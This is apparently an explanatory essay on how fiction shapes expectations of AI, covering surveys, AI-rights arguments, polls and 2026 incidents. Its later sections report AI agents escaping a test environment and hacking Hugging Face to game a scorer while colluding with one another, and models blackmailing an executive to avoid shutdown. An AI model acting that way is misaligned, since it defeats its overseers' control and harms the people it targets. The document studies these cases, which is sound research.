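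Another weakness is that Pauketat and Anthis recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. In 2024 the AIMS team gave the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific and found less moral concern for AI, a lower sense of risk, and 57% support for the ban instead of 66%. Differences in age, income, politics and experience of AI explained little of the gap in moral concern. Averages from Prolific users may therefore be wrong for the country as a whole. The link between fandom and concern might still hold, but this sample is not a reliable guide to its exact size.

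Even if the link is real, it may exist because people who already imagine that machines have minds enjoy stories in which they do. Pauketat and Anthis list several ways fiction could increase moral concern and call for research to test them.

Expressing moral concern in a questionnaire may require no sacrifice. Each participant had a $2 bonus, which they could keep or give to organisations that try to reduce the suffering of non-humans. They gave away 29 cents on average, mostly to animal charities, and the best predictor of how much they gave was whether they avoided animal products.

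### Experiments with sympathetic machines

Several experiments come near to testing whether stories create sympathy for machines, without quite using fiction.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people in total. Participants read short descriptions of an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did, while autonomy had the larger effect on how threatening people found AI. Neither description consistently changed which policies people wanted.

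Writers nearly always make their robots able both to suffer and to act, because a character who can only suffer makes a poor hero. If these results carry over to fiction, a film about a robot that suffers and then takes charge of its life would make a viewer both more sympathetic and more nervous. The viewer's overall opinion of AI rights could then change little, even though they would feel more strongly both for and against them.

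In Allen and Caviola's *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played three rounds of a game with GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot. In each round they could harm the chatbot for a small bonus or spare it. The chatbot vividly acted out suffering when harmed and thanked them when spared. They mostly doubted that it could suffer, but on average they harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), which seems to describe the same study, reports an average of 1.8.

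Even by the lower figure, people took the money in nearly half of the rounds, though both accounts emphasise their reluctance. Many who refused said that harming the AI was "just wrong", or that it would show bad character or a tendency to hurt others. These reasons are close to the Kantian argument for protecting robots from cruelty, and they may explain why an android that cries "I'm real" upsets viewers who know it is a drawing.

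*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) argues that people deny humanlike capacities to robots partly because this lets them use the robots for unpleasant jobs without feeling bad. The owners in *R.U.R.* and "The Second Renaissance" behave in much the same way. One of the paper's experiments presented 600 people with robots that could do everything humans can, in different versions dealing with death and hazardous work, and asked them to rate whether it would be wrong to exploit such a robot or force it to act against its will.

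No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of a story in which machines ask for rights, humans refuse and a war follows. Claims that "The Second Renaissance" has raised or lowered public support for AI rights therefore lack direct evidence.

Such an experiment could use four versions of one story, in which the machines either suffer or feel nothing, and either revolt or emigrate peacefully. Comparing the versions would show whether the revolt gives readers a self-interested reason to treat machines well, or cancels their sympathy for the machines' suffering. Researchers would have to ask about rights and a ban separately, since so many people want both. The Sentience Institute is studying the effects of AI narratives.

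### Could rights prevent a war?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the prudential argument for AI rights more carefully than any film does. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that certain rights would make people safer, whether or not AI systems feel anything. Their argument concerns future systems that can carry out long plans and have goals that humans don't share. Humans and such systems would each have a reason to disable the other first.

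A small game shows the problem. The numbers here are invented. The first in each pair is the humans' payoff and the second is the machines':

| | Machines keep the peace | Machines attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the humans expect the machines to keep the peace, attacking gives the humans 4 instead of 3. If they expect an attack, attacking gives them 1 instead of 0. So they should attack whatever they expect, and the machines can reason the same way. Both end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promising to be peaceful doesn't help, because each side would do better by breaking the promise.

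Now suppose a human wants to pay a machine to design an engine. The design is worth 3 to the human and costs the machine 1 in electricity and time, so at an agreed price of 2, each would gain 1. But if the machine has no standing in court, the human can take the design and refuse to pay, leaving the machine 1 worse off. A machine that can foresee this won't do the work. If it can sue for the 2 it is owed, the human gains nothing by cheating, and the deal goes ahead.

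Two contracts like this add 2 to each side's payoff, as long as there is peace:

| | Machines keep the peace | Machines attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a peaceful opponent, peace now pays 5 and attack pays 4. War has become the worse choice because it would put an end to the contracts. But attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so trust matters. Let $p$ be the chance, in the humans' opinion, that the machines will attack. Keeping the peace is the better bet if:

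$$5(1-p) > 4(1-p) + p, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With ten contracts instead of two, peace has a payoff of 13, and the humans should keep the peace unless they think an attack is more than 90% likely. Salib and Goldstein therefore place their hopes in a long series of small deals that courts can enforce, rather than in one large treaty.

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. They think a right against needless harm, like the protection that some animals have, would do little for human safety. Lima's participants had the opposite preferences, supporting protection from cruelty and rejecting contracts, assets and lawsuits. But support for those three rights also rose the most, by 0.55 to 0.60, when people read that companies and rivers have legal standing. Talking about companies might therefore persuade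 the public of Salib and Goldstein's plan better than talking about slaves.

### Zero One as a counterexample

In "The Second Renaissance", humans attack the machines' state, Zero One, even though it already trades with them. This seems at first to refute the theory.

The table explains the attack if the machines gain much more from trade than the humans do. If trade adds 5 to the machines' payoff and only 0.5 to the humans', peace gives the humans 3.5, but attacking a peaceful Zero One would give them 4. They therefore attack, even though peaceful trade would leave them better off than no trade. If the machines handed over 1 of their gains, peace would give the humans 4.5 and the machines 7, and neither side would want a war, but contract law alone doesn't bring about that transfer.

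Salib and Goldstein could reasonably answer that the film shows trade without secure rights. The machines sell goods from abroad, so human governments can end the trade with a blockade. If machines had owned property and held contracts inside human countries, millions of people would have had a financial stake in keeping the peace. But a legislature that can order a blockade can also repeal a property law. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite extensive trade and courts that enforced contracts.

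Other objections concern the machines' power. The table assumes that war would do both sides great harm, but a machine that expected to win easily might value conquest at 20. It would then take eighteen contracts, not two, to make peace worth more than conquest, and 998 if the machine valued conquest at 1,000. Property could also make this worse over time. An AI that is too weak to attack today can save its earnings and buy computers, so trade might keep the peace only as long as the machines needed it.

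It is also uncertain how much humans would have to sell. People can gain from trading with someone who is better at everything, by doing the work in which their disadvantage is smallest. But developers can copy software, and if another copy costs less than a person's food, there may be no work left that pays enough to live on. The humans' gains from trade would then shrink towards zero, and the second table would again match the first.

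Bryson's objection to legal standing for machines also applies here. A company could assign its riskiest business to an AI that owned almost nothing, leaving victims with only the AI to sue. Critics who think developers can build systems with goals that match people's, or can at least switch off the ones that don't, would say that nobody has to create the opponent Salib and Goldstein propose to bargain with. The AIMS respondents who support a ban take the same position.

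### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids any government body in the state to recognise the personhood of an AI, a body of water, a plant, the weather or an astronomical object.

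The other items in these lists suggest that their main purpose was to prevent legal personhood for nature. Campaigners in several countries had been asking courts and governments to recognise rivers and ecosystems as legal persons, and in Utah some wanted this for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Legislators who wanted to stop that added machines to the list. Lima and colleagues had used the example of a river with legal personhood to make people more open to AI rights, and these legislators seem to have seen the same connection between nature and AI and disliked it.

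In Ohio, Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill in September 2025 that deals only with AI. It would declare all AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from becoming legal persons, marrying, owning property or running companies. It would also hold people responsible for harm their systems cause. A Missouri bill from the same year is titled the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act".

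A legislature can decide who may own a house, but not whether a machine is sentient. A law against AI personhood doesn't need to declare machines non-sentient, since companies are legal persons and feel nothing. The declaration could do harm if evidence of machine suffering ever appeared, because a statute would require Ohio officials to ignore it. Laws like Utah's leave room for a ban on cruelty to machines, the one protection that Lima's participants favoured, but they rule out Salib and Goldstein's scheme, at least in its direct form.

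The three laws and the Ohio bill do not refer to fiction, unlike the European text that proposed personhood. Claggett publicly defends his bill on grounds of liability, and he has played down its most cinematic part, which concerns marriage. He told a local television station that his main concern was an AI acquiring a spouse's legal powers, such as control over a person's money or medical treatment, rather than somebody walking down the aisle with a metal robot.

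## What people expect since chatbots and agents arrived, 2022–2026

Most research on films and attitudes to AI predates ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser talk to an AI system. By 2026, 68% of Americans used AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

### Students before and after ChatGPT

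Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Their interviews allow a rough comparison of how people drew on films before and after ChatGPT came out. Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting.

When the interviewers asked for a very bad future, students described civil wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly about convenience, with robots that cooked, cleaned and washed the dishes, and houses that obeyed spoken commands. The students usually placed the disasters a century or two away, while the good futures seemed much nearer.

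Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of hopeful stories. More than half of the students agreed that the bad future was easier to talk about, and they generally said this was because there are more stories about bad futures. But disasters may be easier to describe whatever the subject, since one failure is enough for a plot, while a good society depends on many things going right. The interviewers could have checked whether the gap is specific to AI by also asking about good and bad futures of another subject, such as medicine.

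Only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. Nearly all the others thought it exaggerated something true.

The later students relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. In 2021–22, students often assumed that AI would not produce real art soon, if ever. By 2024–25 this assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over creative work. Some students felt that using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were, while others reasoned that if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently, the films might be closer to the truth than they had thought.

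The two groups were made up of different people, so the interviews can't show that anyone changed their mind. Vicsek and Pinter also describe the shift without counting how many students in each group relied on films. They cite research suggesting that younger and better educated people may be less afraid of AI, in which case older Hungarians might be more worried than these students. The question also mattered, because someone asked to imagine a "very negative" future will probably think of an extreme film.

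*Are We Becoming More Critical of AI?* (Patil, Jordan and Hassani, 2025) is a two-year study of changing public perceptions of AI, what people use it for, and the part science fiction plays in their views.

### Polls on control and regulation

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series of comparable answers. It asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The 2021 wording was slightly different.

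| Survey | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Almost all of the increase in concern happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. Stories about murderous machines had been popular for decades by then, so long exposure to them can't explain such a sudden change. Two films about dangerous AI, *M3GAN* and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, came out between the two surveys, but such films were already common. It was much more unusual for millions of people to start using a chatbot and for prominent AI researchers to warn publicly, as they did that spring, that the technology could cause human extinction. The experiment by Hou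 and colleagues, in which people read articles about catastrophic risks, suggests that such warnings can change opinions quickly. Fiction may still have helped people make sense of the warnings.

Levels of concern have hardly changed since 2023, although far more people now use AI. If personal experience corrected fears learned from films, concern should have fallen. It may not have fallen because people also worry about other things, such as jobs. In June 2026, 71% of respondents told Pew they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.

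Other polls found similar attitudes. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that trust in AI was low and that a slight majority of respondents thought it was developing faster than they had expected. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of respondents in the same poll thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

None of these questions is about how likely people think AI systems are to escape human control. The Rutgers survey came closest, finding that respondents were more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. Katherine Ognyanova, one of its authors, says that people are concerned about AI "making important decisions without human supervision". But an employer who lets software reject job applicants has chosen to hand over that decision and could take it back, whereas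 Skynet's operators tried to regain control and failed. Someone could be very worried about the first situation without ever thinking about the second.

For many people, control also means control over their own lives. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster describes workers who fear losing control of their careers, and young people in focus groups who thought AI was shifting power. She found that voters worried most about whether they could rely on AI models, and next about losing jobs. A poll that only asked whether people feared "losing control" to AI would count these worries together with fear of a machine revolt.

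The wording of questions about regulation matters a great deal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked 1,330 people in February and March whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence (AI)". Of these, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. There was no option for people who wanted no regulation. The federal government was the most popular choice among both Democrats (57%) and Republicans (48%), and the political scientist Matt Levendusky says in the center's press release that concern about AI is bipartisan.

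In a January 2026 Fox News survey, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 59% said that AI was moving too quickly relative to the government's ability to regulate it properly, 33% said the pace was about right and 6% said it was too slow. In an Ipsos poll from March, 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) includes this result among others that favour regulation. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation, so it had little reason to include polls that pointed the other way. One question, as the memo describes it, asked about candidates who support regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Respondents who want regulation but think the risks are modest can't easily answer that, and the wording suggests large risks to those who haven't thought about them.

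These polls show fairly clearly that most Americans are uneasy about AI and want the government to act. The pollsters didn't ask where people got their expectations, so the answers can't show whether films influenced them. Brewer, Nader and their colleagues did ask about science fiction and sources of information in their surveys, but that was in 2020. Repeating Brewer's survey now could show whether the share of people who mention the end of the world or a takeover has risen from 3%, and whether those people are thinking of Skynet or of something in the news.

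### "Skynet Day"

Pew finished its interviews on 28 June 2026. About three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got out of their restricted environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for example by running programs, instead of only answering questions.

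WTOP News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by saying that James Cameron had warned us. It calls "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July but doesn't say who was using it. It compares the break-in to HAL reading the astronauts' lips, the alien queen in *Aliens* working out how to use a lift, and the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door. The body of the story, though not the headline, says that the Skynet of the films is "not at hand". Hürriyet Daily News published the same text in Turkey as *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*.

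When the Associated Press made these comparisons, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew why the agents had done it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explained why a month later. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to complete as intended. The agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

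The break-in comes closest to a takeover for a purpose, except that the purpose was to pass a test and the agents weren't trying to rule anybody. It doesn't fit a revolt over mistreatment, because freeing the agents wouldn't have changed their reason for cheating. Nor was anyone threatening to shut them down for good. Exercises they could finish or better barriers around the test might have prevented it. The best match among famous films is probably *WarGames*, whose computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it is trying to win a game. The Associated Press story mentions *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *Blade Runner*, but not *WarGames*.

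Part of the investigators' account does resemble a story of oppressed machines rebelling together. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but many of them found a way to exchange messages and wrote excitedly about discovering one another. Some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical but joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". However, they were helping one another to cheat, and a researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases. The investigators also had to rely on another AI system to read most of the records, and warn that it may have given them too charitable a picture.

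Other misbehaviour that researchers described that summer resembles films even less. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers in experimental scenarios. Mislabelling is an unlikely subject for a film, and coaching a whistleblower is something a robot hero might do.

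The Associated Press says that American officials sometimes use the language of *The Terminator* when they discuss military AI, but its example is from 2016. That year General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning that machines able to decide who lives and dies might arrive before people had agreed on rules for them. He was talking about weapons that follow orders too well, as campaigners against killer robots mostly were, not about software that breaks out of a test.

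People who work on AI safety described the break-in without referring to films, perhaps because they wanted people to take it seriously. Logan Graham, who leads a team looking for dangerous abilities in AI systems at the AI company Anthropic, told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

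### Distraction and dismissal

One criticism of film imagery in debates on AI is that it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Isabella Hermann made this argument about *The Terminator* in 2018, and Vicsek and Pinter think their interviews with students support it. The bad futures the students described were mostly about conscious machines and the collapse of civilisation. They paid less attention to biased algorithms, lost jobs and misinformation, especially before ChatGPT. Vicsek and Pinter add that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem far away.

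But the interviewers asked the students to look 50 to 100 years ahead, a question unlikely to draw out concerns about present harms. When pollsters ask about worries without mentioning the distant future, people readily give ordinary ones. In one poll that RealClearPolling reports, 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs from AI, 24% about blackouts and 21% about losing jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area. These answers suggest that fear of an AI rebellion has not kept people from worrying about everyday problems. However, polls can offer only the worries that pollsters think of, and these answers don't show how much attention the same people would have paid to, say, biased software without films about robots.

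The opposite complaint is that people dismiss real risks because they sound like films. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technologies such as nuclear weapons and AI, has faced this problem for years. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first talked about risks from AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objects that people tend to picture a powerful AI as a schemer, when actual AI systems have no malice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to hate anyone to do so, but a reader who expects a schemer and knows that computers don't hate anyone may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

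Vicsek and Pinter also think that resemblance to a film may make real concerns look less serious. They suggest this as an implication of their interviews, in which students placed the danger a century or two away, an estimate that would be far too late if some version of it appears in 2026. Charli Carpenter found no such effect from the phrase "killer robots", but she tested only that phrase, and ten years of articles illustrated with the Terminator could have more influence.

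The complaints that people take film plots too seriously and that they don't take them seriously enough can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. They can apply to different people, or even to one person who thinks of a robot war whenever someone mentions AI, decides that it is silly, and stops thinking about AI altogether. That person then pays no attention to biased software or to agents that ignore their limits.

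An experiment could measure both effects at once. Half of the participants would read a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in, and the other half would read the same account with a Skynet headline and a picture of a Terminator. Everyone would then say how serious the incident was, how soon something worse might happen, and how much the government should spend on this problem compared with biased software or lost jobs. If the film imagery distracts people, those who see it should want less spent on bias and jobs. If it makes them dismiss the risk, they should rate the incident as less serious. Bingaman and colleagues found that pictures of Skynet had little effect on general support for AI, but they didn't ask questions of this kind.

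The Future of Life Institute has responded by paying for more hopeful stories about AI. It has sponsored a contest for teams that imagine futures with friendly AI and, with several partners, another for television scripts. The winning scriptwriter apparently still needed something to go wrong, and set the story in a town where AI serves everyone equally until somebody commits a murder.

### Stories in the training data

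Stories about AI may also affect AI systems, partly through users' expectations and more directly through the human-written text the systems are trained on. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study described in Scientific American, people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they had expected. A company first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection taken mostly from the internet, a stage called pretraining, and then trains it further to act as a helpful assistant. The collection contains plenty of fiction in which AI turns on people, along with essays and research papers that explain why real AI might do so. A model that has to predict what an AI would do next may therefore predict something sinister, and then do it.

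*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy". It suggests removing text about AI doom from the training data, but notes that this may make the model less capable in general. The concern is mostly about speculation that AI will be hard to control, much of which isn't fiction.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought the idea to the wider public in May 2026. A year earlier, it had published a test in which an AI system handles an invented company's email. The system learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies often threatened to expose him. Much like HAL, they were trying to prevent their own shutdown, though they used blackmail rather than murder.

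Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, the rest of its training might have had a bad side effect, or the training in good behaviour might have left gaps. They decided that gaps were largely responsible. Anthropic had taught Claude to behave well mainly in conversations, but in this test it was acting alone with access to an email account. They think that the model, without relevant training, treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. They say it "most likely" learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction.

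In a similar test, about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model was playing a character, and that Anthropic had taught good behaviour mostly to the character called Claude. The test doesn't show where the model learned to play the other characters that way.

The researchers also tried to change those ideas with fiction. They had a model write stories about AI systems that follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act. They then trained a model on the stories before its assistant training. The model misbehaved less in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well. When Kutasov and colleagues combined a large set of such stories with other documents about the constitution,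 the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents made bad behaviour 1.3 to 3 times less common than using the documents alone.

So good stories can improve a model. That doesn't prove that bad stories made it worse, because the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones. Training data with no stories in it also worked very well. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. If training on such advice can also fix the problem, we can't infer much about its cause from the success of the stories.

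There is also an explanation that doesn't involve science fiction. In one sample of reasoning that Anthropic published, the model's grounds for using the affair are that its goal is to serve American interests and that it can't do so after a shutdown. A capable model might reach this conclusion without having read about HAL. The two explanations are difficult to tell apart, because a model imitating HAL would probably produce the same reasoning.

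A better test would be to train several models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with four models that were small by current standards. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, including general discussion and fictional villains such as HAL. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved badly (for the third model) or well (for the fourth).

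Each model then answered thousands of questions with two options, one of them harmful. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The extra documents described situations like those in some of the questions, and the researchers kept other questions back to see whether any effect would spread. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices before any assistant training:

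| Text about AI in training | Questions matched to the extra documents | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models, but the evidence that it made them behave badly is weaker than it looks. The extra documents raised harmful choices by six points, to 51%, on the matched questions and made no difference on the others. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful option half the time, so 51% looks more like no preference than hostility. The good examples had a much larger effect, which also spread to the questions the researchers had held back.

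After all four models had the same assistant training, the one trained on extra examples of bad behaviour made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. If that is right, removing every depiction of an evil computer from the training text could be a mistake. The model trained on good examples still did best. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

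The experiment can't show how much of this was due to fiction. The filter removed news and research about AI as well as stories, and the extra documents included textbooks, lecture transcripts and news articles as well as science fiction and film plots. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also point out that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over many steps, and that the companies with the most capable models use more elaborate training than they did.

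Fiction might matter less to public expectations of AI than the headlines of May 2026 did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. In Euronews, Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) said that Anthropic thought fictional stories online were the reason. The Jerusalem Post repeated The Next Web's account that AI systems may learn from science fiction to rebel when someone tries to deactivate them.

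Anthropic was partly responsible for this. The Ars Technica article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reports that the company attributed the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text includes much besides fiction, such as warnings by AI researchers, but this explanation omits the gaps in Anthropic's own training, which the technical post held largely responsible. Both accounts could be true, since the model could have learned the behaviour from the text and the training could have failed to correct it. But a headline about gaps in safety training is less entertaining than one about evil robots, and less flattering to the company. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter version for the public, draws lessons about how to train a model well and presents fictional stories as part of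 the remedy.

On 3 October 2026, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented internet science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail. According to the corrected version, the research gives no factual basis for blaming the novelists whose work was in the training data.
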